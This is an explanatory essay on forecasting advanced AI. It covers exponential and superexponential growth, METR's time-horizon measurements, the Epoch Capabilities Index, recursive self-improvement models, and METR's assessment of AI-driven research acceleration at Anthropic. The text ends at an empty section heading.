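# Does rapid growth in AI capability make advanced AI nearer than it appears?

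## What is growing, and what "near" means

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, such as writing software without human programmers or doing most office work. People judge how near that is in two ways, which give very different answers. One is to look at what current systems get wrong, which is still a lot, so advanced AI seems far off. The other is trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. Forecasters who do this focus less on how many errors remain than on how fast they are disappearing, and often conclude that advanced AI is a few years away or less.

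Both judgements can rest on the same data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimated that the company's AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own) completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents failed at most of these tasks, and OpenAI says humans are still central to the work. Someone who tried the agents in October would notice the failures, but would need the earlier figure to see that the completion rate had doubled.

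Lists of what AI cannot do soon go out of date. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) points out that until about a decade ago it was easy to name simple things that people could do and AI could not, such as identifying the object in a picture, and that it is now hard to give any such list that stays true. This is a reason to distrust such lists as a measure of how far off advanced AI is, but it does not show that a chart would be more reliable. A success rate is also a poor quantity to chart, because a rate of 46% can double only once before it nears 100%. A forecast needs a quantity without a built-in ceiling and a claim about how that quantity grows.

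### Four shapes of growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in each equal stretch of time, and exponentially if it grows by the same factor. An exponentially growing quantity always takes the same time to double, called its doubling time. In superexponential growth, the doubling time gets shorter. A logistic curve is S-shaped. It starts almost exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

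Charts of AI progress often use a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the value by a fixed number (1, 10, 100) instead of adding a fixed number (1, 2, 3), as on a linear scale. The same growth looks quite different on the two scales.

| Growth | Size *y* at time *t* | On an ordinary scale | On a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Straight line | Steep at first, then ever flatter |
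| Exponential | *y* = *a* × 2^(*t*/*d*) | Ever steeper curve | Straight line |
| Superexponential (simplest case) | *y* = *a* / (1 − *t*/*T*) | Even more sharply rising curve | Curve that bends upward |
| Logistic | *y* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))) | S-shape | Nearly straight, then flat |

Here *a* is the starting size, *b* the amount gained per unit of time, *d* the doubling time, *K* the ceiling, *m* the midpoint of the S-curve and *k* its steepness. The superexponential formula goes to infinity at time *T*, so it must stop describing anything real before then.

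Linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart early on. If a quantity grows from one hour to two in the first four months, then two years from the start it will have reached 7 hours under linear growth and 64 hours under exponential growth.

For exponential growth, the wait until some required level follows from one formula:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(required level ÷ present level)

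The logarithm counts doublings, so log₂ 8 is 3 because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, and the threshold that matters is tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours. Getting from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings, which is 14 months if the doubling time is four months and 24 months if it is seven. For tasks that take a working year, which are twelve times as long, the wait only about doubles, to 28 or 49 months.

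This is why a large remaining gap need not mean a long wait. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks that such charts badly overstate what AI can do, but still grants that even a hundredfold shortfall is only about seven doublings. Misjudging the present level by a factor of two moves the forecast date by one doubling time. An error in the doubling time is worse, because it scales the whole wait. The formula holds only while the doubling time stays constant. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes a tenth less time than the one before, seven doublings take about 21 months instead of 28.

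### How METR measures a time horizon

The quantity that forecasters most often put into this formula is the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which an AI system succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, publishes the measurements. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the procedure:

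1. Collect tasks whose results a program can score. The first set had 170, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of four files takes a person three seconds. Writing a script that converts data between two formats takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulator with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours.
2. Time human experts on the tasks. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, and took the geometric mean of their successful attempts as the length of the task.
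3. Run the AI system on the same tasks, several times each, and mark every run as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve that gives the probability of success *p* for a task of length *t*: *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*))). The fit finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the system's results.
5. Read off the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives exactly 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

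Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a system with a two-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of 20 to 30 minutes at 80%.

The curve in step 4 is also logistic, but it runs over task length, not time, so its shape has no bearing on whether progress levels off. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who re-analysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that the fit does not use release dates. METR uses them afterwards to plot each system's horizon against its release date. The exponential trend on that plot is therefore a finding rather than a product of the method.

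A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the system works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on any one task can be very different. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. When METR had people fix issues in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers.

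METR's trend is more reliable than the individual points on it. Its enlarged set of 228 tasks includes 31 that take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on only 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. By the formula above, that is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a doubling time of four months, which is tolerable for most purposes. The doubling time itself could change if the stronger professionals got the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

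Equal steps on the logarithmic axis may not be equal steps in difficulty, either. Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold gains.

The 228 tasks no longer measure the best systems well. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set, and even lower estimates can be imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, give METR's current measurement, from November, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America (2026) reports,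 in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, that exponential gains continue on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly, while models remain weaker on work that takes judgement.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's time horizon covers mostly software work. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for a model's general ability, which the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, or standard AI tests. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models all score near zero and a few years later new ones all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by combining benchmarks. When the same models have taken two tests, their scores show which test is harder. A chain of these overlaps puts models on one scale even if they never took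 the same test.

The formula resembles METR's. A model of ability *C* on a benchmark of difficulty *D* should score 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))), where the slope *α* sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, about 145. On ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, a model of ability 140 should score 25% and a model of ability 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, which has a gentler slope, the same models should score 39% and 59%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

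The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, there is no top score, and only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. A linear rise in the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon can therefore represent the same progress. Ho and colleagues found this pattern, with ability rising linearly while the corresponding time horizon doubled about every five months.

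Whether AI progress "is exponential" therefore depends partly on what one counts. The essay *General capability* argues that general ability has no natural unit, just as going from an IQ of 85 to 100 is not really the same increase as going from 115 to 130. This seems right, and it is a reason to prefer time horizons for setting dates, because hours of human work at least mean something outside the test. The ECI is better for comparing speeds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own version, AECI, which METR used to estimate how fast Anthropic's models are improving, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

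### Which AI, and which date

The formula also needs a required level, and forecasters often misunderstand each other about what that level is. The blogger Zvi complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people have different milestones in mind. People use "advanced AI" to mean at least three things.

The nearest milestone is AI that automates coding. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls it the Automated Coder (AC) and defines it as AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Time horizons bear most directly on this milestone, but even here, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. Some months earlier, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the 80% horizon needed from three years to one because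 Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). At a doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the expected arrival of AC about six months earlier.

Automating AI research is a higher bar, because researchers also choose the questions and judge the results. The AI Futures Project's milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

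Another milestone is AI that does most white-collar work, which is what many people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AI Futures Project sets a higher bar for AGI, requiring AI to match top human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's trend is little help in predicting when such AI will come, because the tasks are well defined, technical and involve almost no interaction with other people. METR itself warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs.

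Each milestone also has two dates, one when a system could do the work and one when the economy looks different because of it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, note that real problems are messier than test questions and that people need time to fit AI into their work. The delay between the two dates varies a lot. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. The delay is probably shortest inside AI companies, which build the systems and use them the same week, and much longer in hospitals or courts. So someone who expects SAR in 2027 and someone who expects little change in most offices by 2030 may not disagree.

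Forecasters disagree about the terms of the formula and fall into roughly four camps. Some expect the doubling time to stay about as short as it has been, so that even a large gap would close within a few years. Others expect the doubling time to shrink because AI now helps to build better AI. A third group thinks the money, computing power or ideas behind the growth will run short, and that what looks exponential today is the early part of a logistic curve. Critics such as Naam argue that the charts measure the wrong thing, because AI does far worse at real work, and improves at it more slowly, than at tidy tasks with checkable answers.

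## The case that steady exponential growth brings advanced AI close

The best-known statement of this view is *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, a September 2025 essay by Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who earlier worked on the game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and MuZero at DeepMind. Many commentators were then calling AI a bubble, and the essay compares them with the politicians and journalists of early 2020. Anyone who extended the curve of Covid cases could see a global pandemic coming, but most public figures kept treating the virus as a remote or local problem.

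Schrittwieser thinks people now misread AI in much the same way. They watch a model write a program, notice the errors and conclude that AI will never do the job as well as a person, though a few years earlier machines writing programs at all was science fiction. Or they try two models in a row, see little difference and decide that progress has stopped. But if time horizons double every seven months, a model released two months after another should have a time horizon only about 22% longer, a difference few people would notice in a chat.

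Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them the model had kept repeating an action that did not work. Only 2 of 32 failures by o1, which OpenAI released about a year later, were of this kind. Cases of giving up too early rose from 8 to 16, but o1 was failing at harder tasks. So a weakness that looks basic can nearly vanish in about a year, though this does not show that every weakness will.

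Schrittwieser extended two curves, METR's time horizon and one from GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals from 44 occupations compare AI work with human work without knowing which is which. He expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, at least one model to match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026, and models to often outperform experts by the end of 2027. *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, an interview from the next month, reached similar dates based on a doubling every three to four months.

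The eight-hour date can be reconstructed from GPT-5's time horizon, which was about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Reaching eight hours requires 1.8 more doublings, which would take until about March 2026 at four months per doubling and until about September at seven. The dates for matching experts are less certain, because GDPval was new and its score is a success rate, which cannot exceed 100%.

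The Covid comparison also has a limit, since epidemics typically follow a logistic curve, in which growth is roughly exponential at first and then levels off. But the warnings people gave in February 2020 depended on only a few more doublings in cases, and the case for advanced AI being close likewise depends on only a few more doublings in capability.

In *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, contrasts people who judge AI by what it does today with people who project its progress forward. He compares the arrival of ChatGPT to the moment before a tsunami when the sea draws back and most people on the beach carry on as before. By 2026, he writes, most have left the beach, but many still ignore the forecasts and think they can sit out the wave in a high-rise. He calls the habit of underestimating AI progress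 "exponential blindness", citing a preprint that predicted a plateau on the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models.

Naam wants forecasters to become "AI empiricists" now that AI companies publish data on real work. Contrasting empiricists with extrapolators is a little unfair, because extrapolators also start from measurements, though Naam thinks they extend the wrong ones. Much of the dispute is therefore about which data to extend.

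### Why advanced AI would look far off until late

Suppose a system is at 1% of the level a milestone requires. It needs to grow a hundredfold, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 doublings. Halfway through that time, after 3.3 doublings, it has grown tenfold and is only at 10%. One doubling time before the end, it is still at 50%.

With a doubling time of seven months, the whole climb takes just under four years:

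| Time since the start | Share of the required level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 year | 3% |
| 2 years | 11% |
| 3 years | 35% |
| 3 years 10½ months | 100% |

After two years, an observer who assumed linear growth would see a gain of ten percentage points and expect to wait another 18 years, but the actual wait would be less than two years.

METR's figures have followed this pattern. If the required level is a working month, or 167 hours, then OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had reached 1% of it, with a horizon of about two hours. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had reached 7%, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Someone who looked only at the share still missing would have seen it fall from 99% to 93% in ten months and could easily have thought that little had happened.

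This arithmetic does not show that advanced AI is close, because a system at 10% of the required level looks the same whether it is about to double three more times or stall. The argument therefore depends on the growth rate.

### METR's record

The main evidence for fast, sustained growth is METR's series of time horizons. The 2025 study by Kwa and colleagues covered about a dozen leading models. Of its 170 tasks, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software problems that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and 7 were eight-hour research problems in machine learning. METR wrote the other 66, which take people 30 seconds or less, to measure models from before 2023 as well.

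GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, which is nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240. The first version of the study, from March 2025, ended with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes and also found a doubling time of about seven months, as Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported.

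The trend is more reliable than its individual points, partly because it depends less on which tasks METR chose. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. If METR happened to choose ones that are easy for AI, it would overestimate every model's horizon, but its estimate of the growth from one model to the next would change much less.

Kwa and colleagues tested the trend in several ways. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon. When they dropped the 66 short tasks and fitted only the models from 2023 to 2025, the result still agreed with the trend since 2019. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate test of real bug fixes from open-source projects, horizons also grew exponentially, doubling about every 70 days. That doubling time is probably too short, because the estimates of how long people take seem too low for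 the easiest fixes. METR also found that, for models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the simplest superexponential curve.

In January 2026 METR switched to its enlarged set of 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. It did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the trend line from 2019 uses their old values.

| Models released | Tasks | Doubling time in days | Growth per year |
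|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 on | 170 | 196 (range 162–223) | 3.6 times |
| 2019 on | 228 | 196.5 | 3.6 times |
| 2023 on | 170 | 165 (range 129–211) | 4.6 times |
| 2023 on | 228 | 130.8 (range 107–161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 on | 170 | 109 | 10 times |
| 2024 on | 228 | 89 | 17 times |

These numbers are better evidence that growth is fast than that it is steady. The long-run figure barely changed, but recent models have improved faster than the long-run trend, and how much faster depends partly on which tasks are used. With the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The figures from 2024 on also come from few models, so the 89-day doubling time is a poor basis for a forecast.

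People who expect steady growth can point out that the sudden jumps some forecasters thought possible did not come. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, so growth sped up but without a very large jump.

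The Claude Opus 4.6 estimate did the most to suggest a jump, but it is also one of the least certain. METR estimated 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. The range is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR little basis for an upper limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have turned an estimate of 14½ hours into one of 8 or 20. Measured from o3 ten months earlier, 12 hours implies a doubling time of just under four months. The low end of the range implies nearly eight months and the high end two, so this result by itself is consistent with both the old trend and a dramatic acceleration. METR calculated the 130.8-day figure before the model came out, so that figure does not depend on it.

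On METR's tasks, the eight-hour day that Schrittwieser predicted probably arrived a few months early at a 50% success rate. It was late at 80%, where the chart that Naam reproduces puts Claude Mythos Preview, METR's leading model in spring 2026, at about four hours. Newsroom America reported that the exponential growth was continuing in November.

### What the argument assumes

Getting from this record to the conclusion that advanced AI is close takes three premises:

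1. The time horizon tracks the ability that matters for the milestone.
2. The trend persists until the horizon reaches the required level.
3. The required level is finite.

If all three assumptions hold, the formula for the time to a threshold gives the date. Someone who thinks advanced AI is far off has to reject at least one of the assumptions or argue that the required level is enormous, and pointing out that today's systems make many mistakes does neither.

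The first premise requires AI's horizon at real work to grow about as fast as its measured horizon on METR's tasks, but the two need not be equal. If the horizon at real work were always a tenth as long, the milestone would come 3.3 doublings later, which is 23 months at seven months per doubling and 13 months at four. Kwa and colleagues say that even if their measurements are off by a factor of ten, the trend leads in under a decade to agents that do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

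There is some evidence that the trend extends to messier tasks and other domains. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources, novelty or surroundings that change during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as quickly as on the others. This is only partial evidence about real work, because even the messy tasks had automatic scoring, which real work rarely has. In follow-up work on other domains, METR found similar exponential trends, though levels of capability differed widely between domains.

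*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) takes the very clear trend line as a sign that METR is measuring something real. That is probably right, but what METR measures could still be narrow, and models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

Another common objection is that an assistant that fails half the time is of little use. The same paper replies that whatever AI can do at a 50% success rate now, it will do at 80% after two more doublings, which would take 14 months if each takes seven. This reply is good for work that someone checks afterwards but weaker for work that needs 99% reliability. METR expects the length of tasks that AI can complete with 99% reliability to follow a similar trend, but has not measured it because that would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

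One can defend the second premise by explaining what drives the growth or by pointing to how long it has lasted. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from May 2026, argues from how long it has lasted, for people who distrust the explanations. It grants that every exponential eventually flattens, but argues that we can't infer from this when it will happen. The yearly World Energy Outlook repeatedly predicted that growth in solar power was about to level off, but the growth continued. United Nations forecasters kept expecting falling birth rates to settle, and in many countries they kept falling.

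The essay uses Lindy's law as its default, a rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. It illustrates this with a geyser that has a sign giving the time of the last eruption. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, another in the next hour is very unlikely, because a visitor would have to arrive at the end of an enormous wait. If it was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

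The rule has a simple derivation. Suppose a trend has lasted *T* years and nobody knows what drives it, so that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in its lifetime. The trend has more than *t* years left only if less than *T* / (*T* + *t*) of its lifetime has passed. Since every fraction is equally likely, that expression is also the probability:

chance that the trend lasts another *t* years = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

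Dating the AI trend from 2019 makes *T* seven years. The trend then has a 50% chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two, the latter being the figure in the essay.

This formula can use doublings instead of years. Seven years at seven months per doubling makes 12 doublings. From a horizon of 16 hours, a working month is 3.4 doublings away, so the chance of reaching it before the trend breaks is 12 / (12 + 3.4), or 78%. For a working year, about seven doublings away, the chance is 63%. The four-month pace gives the same odds, because it goes back only about four years, which is also 12 doublings. Combining the four-month doubling time with the seven-year record would overstate the odds.

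A long unbroken trend is some evidence that the trend will continue, and people who predict a bend soon should give a reason for the date. But a 37% chance of a break before the year-long horizon is not small. The calculation also assumes complete ignorance, and people know quite a lot about what AI progress costs. According to the essay itself, it is better to understand the process, as with the airspeed record, where a good engineer could have predicted the limit of about 3,500 km/h.

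Famous long trends can mislead too, because people remember the ones that lasted. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip keeps doubling, which held for more than 50 years. But Gordon Moore first predicted a doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised that to every two years. Growth continued at the slower rate, so anyone still relying on the first figure would have expected each later milestone in half the time it took.

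The newspaper also reports that AI companies compete over their time-horizon scores and have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the curve rising. This makes the second premise more plausible, since a trend is more likely to continue when many rich companies are working to continue it. But it also weakens the first premise, because companies competing on a score may raise it faster than they improve the ability it is meant to measure.

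Kwa and colleagues chose one working month as the required horizon for two reasons. Under an earlier definition by the researcher Richard Ngo, an AI that outperformed most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would be able to write large applications, found startups and make scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly how long a new employee takes to become useful, so a system with that horizon might pick up the background knowledge that METR's tasks leave out. Both reasons are plausible, but neither is based on a measurement, and Kwa and colleagues note that a month-long horizon on software tasks is not the same as one on all tasks.

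Some milestones may require an infinite time horizon. Skilled people can keep a project going for years by noticing their errors and changing course, and an AI that did this as well as they do could succeed at tasks of any length. Its time horizon would be infinite, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge for a future AGI. A quantity with a constant doubling time always stays finite, so steady exponential growth can bring AI to a century of human work but not to an infinite horizon. To reach that, the doubling time would have to shrink.

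## The case that AI-assisted research makes the growth itself speed up

The usual reason to expect a shrinking doubling time is that AI companies use their own models to build better ones. The process is a loop:

1. A company trains a model and gives it to its own researchers, sometimes months before the public can use it.
2. The model writes code, runs experiments and analyses results, so the same people get through more research in a month.
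3. Some of that research leads to better training methods, better data or software that gets more out of each chip.
4. The next model therefore comes sooner, or is more capable than it would have been.
5. That model does a larger share of the work in the next round.

The mathematician I. J. Good described such a process in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion. It is now called recursive self-improvement (RSI). The Indian Express uses that term only for AI that designs its successor without human involvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses it for every stage from slight AI help onwards. The broader meaning is more useful for forecasting, because the process could shorten doubling times long before human involvement ends.

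### What decides whether the loop accelerates

A feedback loop does not necessarily speed up progress. If a new model makes research 20% faster but the next improvement takes 20% more work to find, progress continues at the same pace. With 30% more work, progress slows.

The standard model, which Ord takes from the economics of growth, expresses this in one equation:

gain in *A* per unit of time = *k* × *A*^*r*

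Here *A* is some measure of AI ability, *k* is a constant and *r* is the strength of the feedback. If *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and *A* goes to infinity at a finite date.

Two effects reduce *r*. Suppose AI does all the research and *A* is its efficiency, so that doubling *A* lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by only 2^*λ*, where *λ* is at most 1, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which divides the output by 2^*β*. So *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, and the loop accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*.

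In this model each doubling takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. If *λ* exceeds *β* by 0.15, each doubling is about 10% shorter than the last. Nobody can measure *β* or *λ* well, and a small error in either can change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

People still do much of the research, which weakens the feedback loop. If writing code takes half of a researcher's week, a model that writes it instantly only doubles that researcher's pace.

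### The arithmetic of a shrinking doubling time

If the first doubling takes a time *D* and each later one takes a fraction *q* less than the one before, the times form a geometric series:

time for *n* doublings = *D* × (1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*) / *q*

As *n* grows, (1 − *q*)^*n* shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings take a total time of *D* / *q*. Ord recounts a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling in speed takes two years. The next takes one year because the AI researchers now run twice as fast, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. With *D* = 2 years and *q* = 0.5, computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

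The table uses *D* = 3.6 months, which is about METR's 109-day figure for models released from 2024 on.

| Each doubling compared with the last | 7 doublings | 14 doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 34 months | 101 months | Never |
| The same | 25 months | 50 months | Never |
| 5% shorter | 22 months | 37 months | 72 months |
| 10% shorter | 19 months | 28 months | 36 months |
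| 20% shorter | 14 months | 17 months | 18 months |

A 10% shrinkage brings a working-year horizon, about seven doublings away, only about six months closer, but it matters much more for later milestones.

The acceleration is also hard to detect early on. With *q* = 0.1, the first two doublings take 6.8 months instead of 7.2, a difference of 11 days. METR's finding that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 better than a hyperbola is therefore weak evidence on whether doubling times have begun to shrink slightly.

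### Why the formula cannot hold for ever

The formula treats progress as continuous, but each trip round the loop takes time, because a company has to train a model, test it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls this time the generation time. Growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero so quickly that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period. If it does, each trip can add little, as long as the total keeps growing without limit.

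Suppose every trip takes 3.6 months, but the first multiplies ability by 2, the second by 4 and the third by 16. These trips contain one, two and four doublings, so the doubling time falls from 3.6 months to 1.8 and then 0.9. The seven doublings take under 11 months, which is faster than anything in the table. But ability is finite at every date, because only finitely many trips have happened by then. Ord thinks this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but never infinite, is much more likely than the economic models imply.

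The generation time probably can't fall below some minimum. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving the main stage of model training takes months. Rewriting a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system and the gains soon run out.

If each trip around the loop multiplies ability by the same factor, a minimum generation time also sets a minimum doubling time. In that case, Ord expects growth to start as an exponential at human speed, become superexponential while AI shortens the loop, settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off. A formula with a constant *q* could fit only the superexponential phase.

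This limit makes little difference for milestones a few doublings away. With *D* = 3.6 months and *q* = 0.1, the fourteenth doubling is the first to take less than a month, so a one-month floor would not change the 19-month figure for seven doublings. A three-month floor would raise it to 22 months, still less than the 25 months at a constant pace. Ord also notes that AI could be dangerous without any runaway growth, since a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

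Some milestones may require an infinite time horizon. Ord compares the time horizon to an engineer's mean time between failures, so an infinite horizon for a certain kind of task means only that a system never fails at it. That system may still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. The horizon could therefore become infinite at a finite date without AI reaching the milestone.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

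METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provides the most direct evidence that AI-assisted research has started to speed up progress. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. According to the extracts that Zvi reproduces, its data included benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, headcount, the amount of code staff produced, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld some information that it considered too sensitive.

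Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, on AECI, the company's own capabilities index. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

If each doubling of the time horizon still corresponds to the same number of AECI points, a pace 1.9 times as fast would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 3.7 months.

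METR's estimate depends heavily on recent, unreleased models. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that have not been released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Zvi grants that, from the public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise grew at an unchanged pace.

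METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. The gains come mainly from AI assisting human researchers.

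The 80% guess implies that AI had a smaller effect than the headline suggests. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace would have reached about 1.2 without the extra AI help, so that help made progress about 1.6 times as fast. This roughly fits Anthropic's August risk report, which, according to Benzinga (2026), said the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which also read a private version, said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

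One doubling of the pace does not show that doubling times will keep shrinking, because Anthropic may have moved from one steady pace to a faster one. But METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months. METR also saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it is not confident about this because its picture of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

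Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and state where they depended on removed material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

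Access to the full evidence might not settle the matter either. METR says much of it allows several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine them. One reason to take the conclusion seriously is that METR's staff had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on computing power.

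### Other explanations for the speed-up

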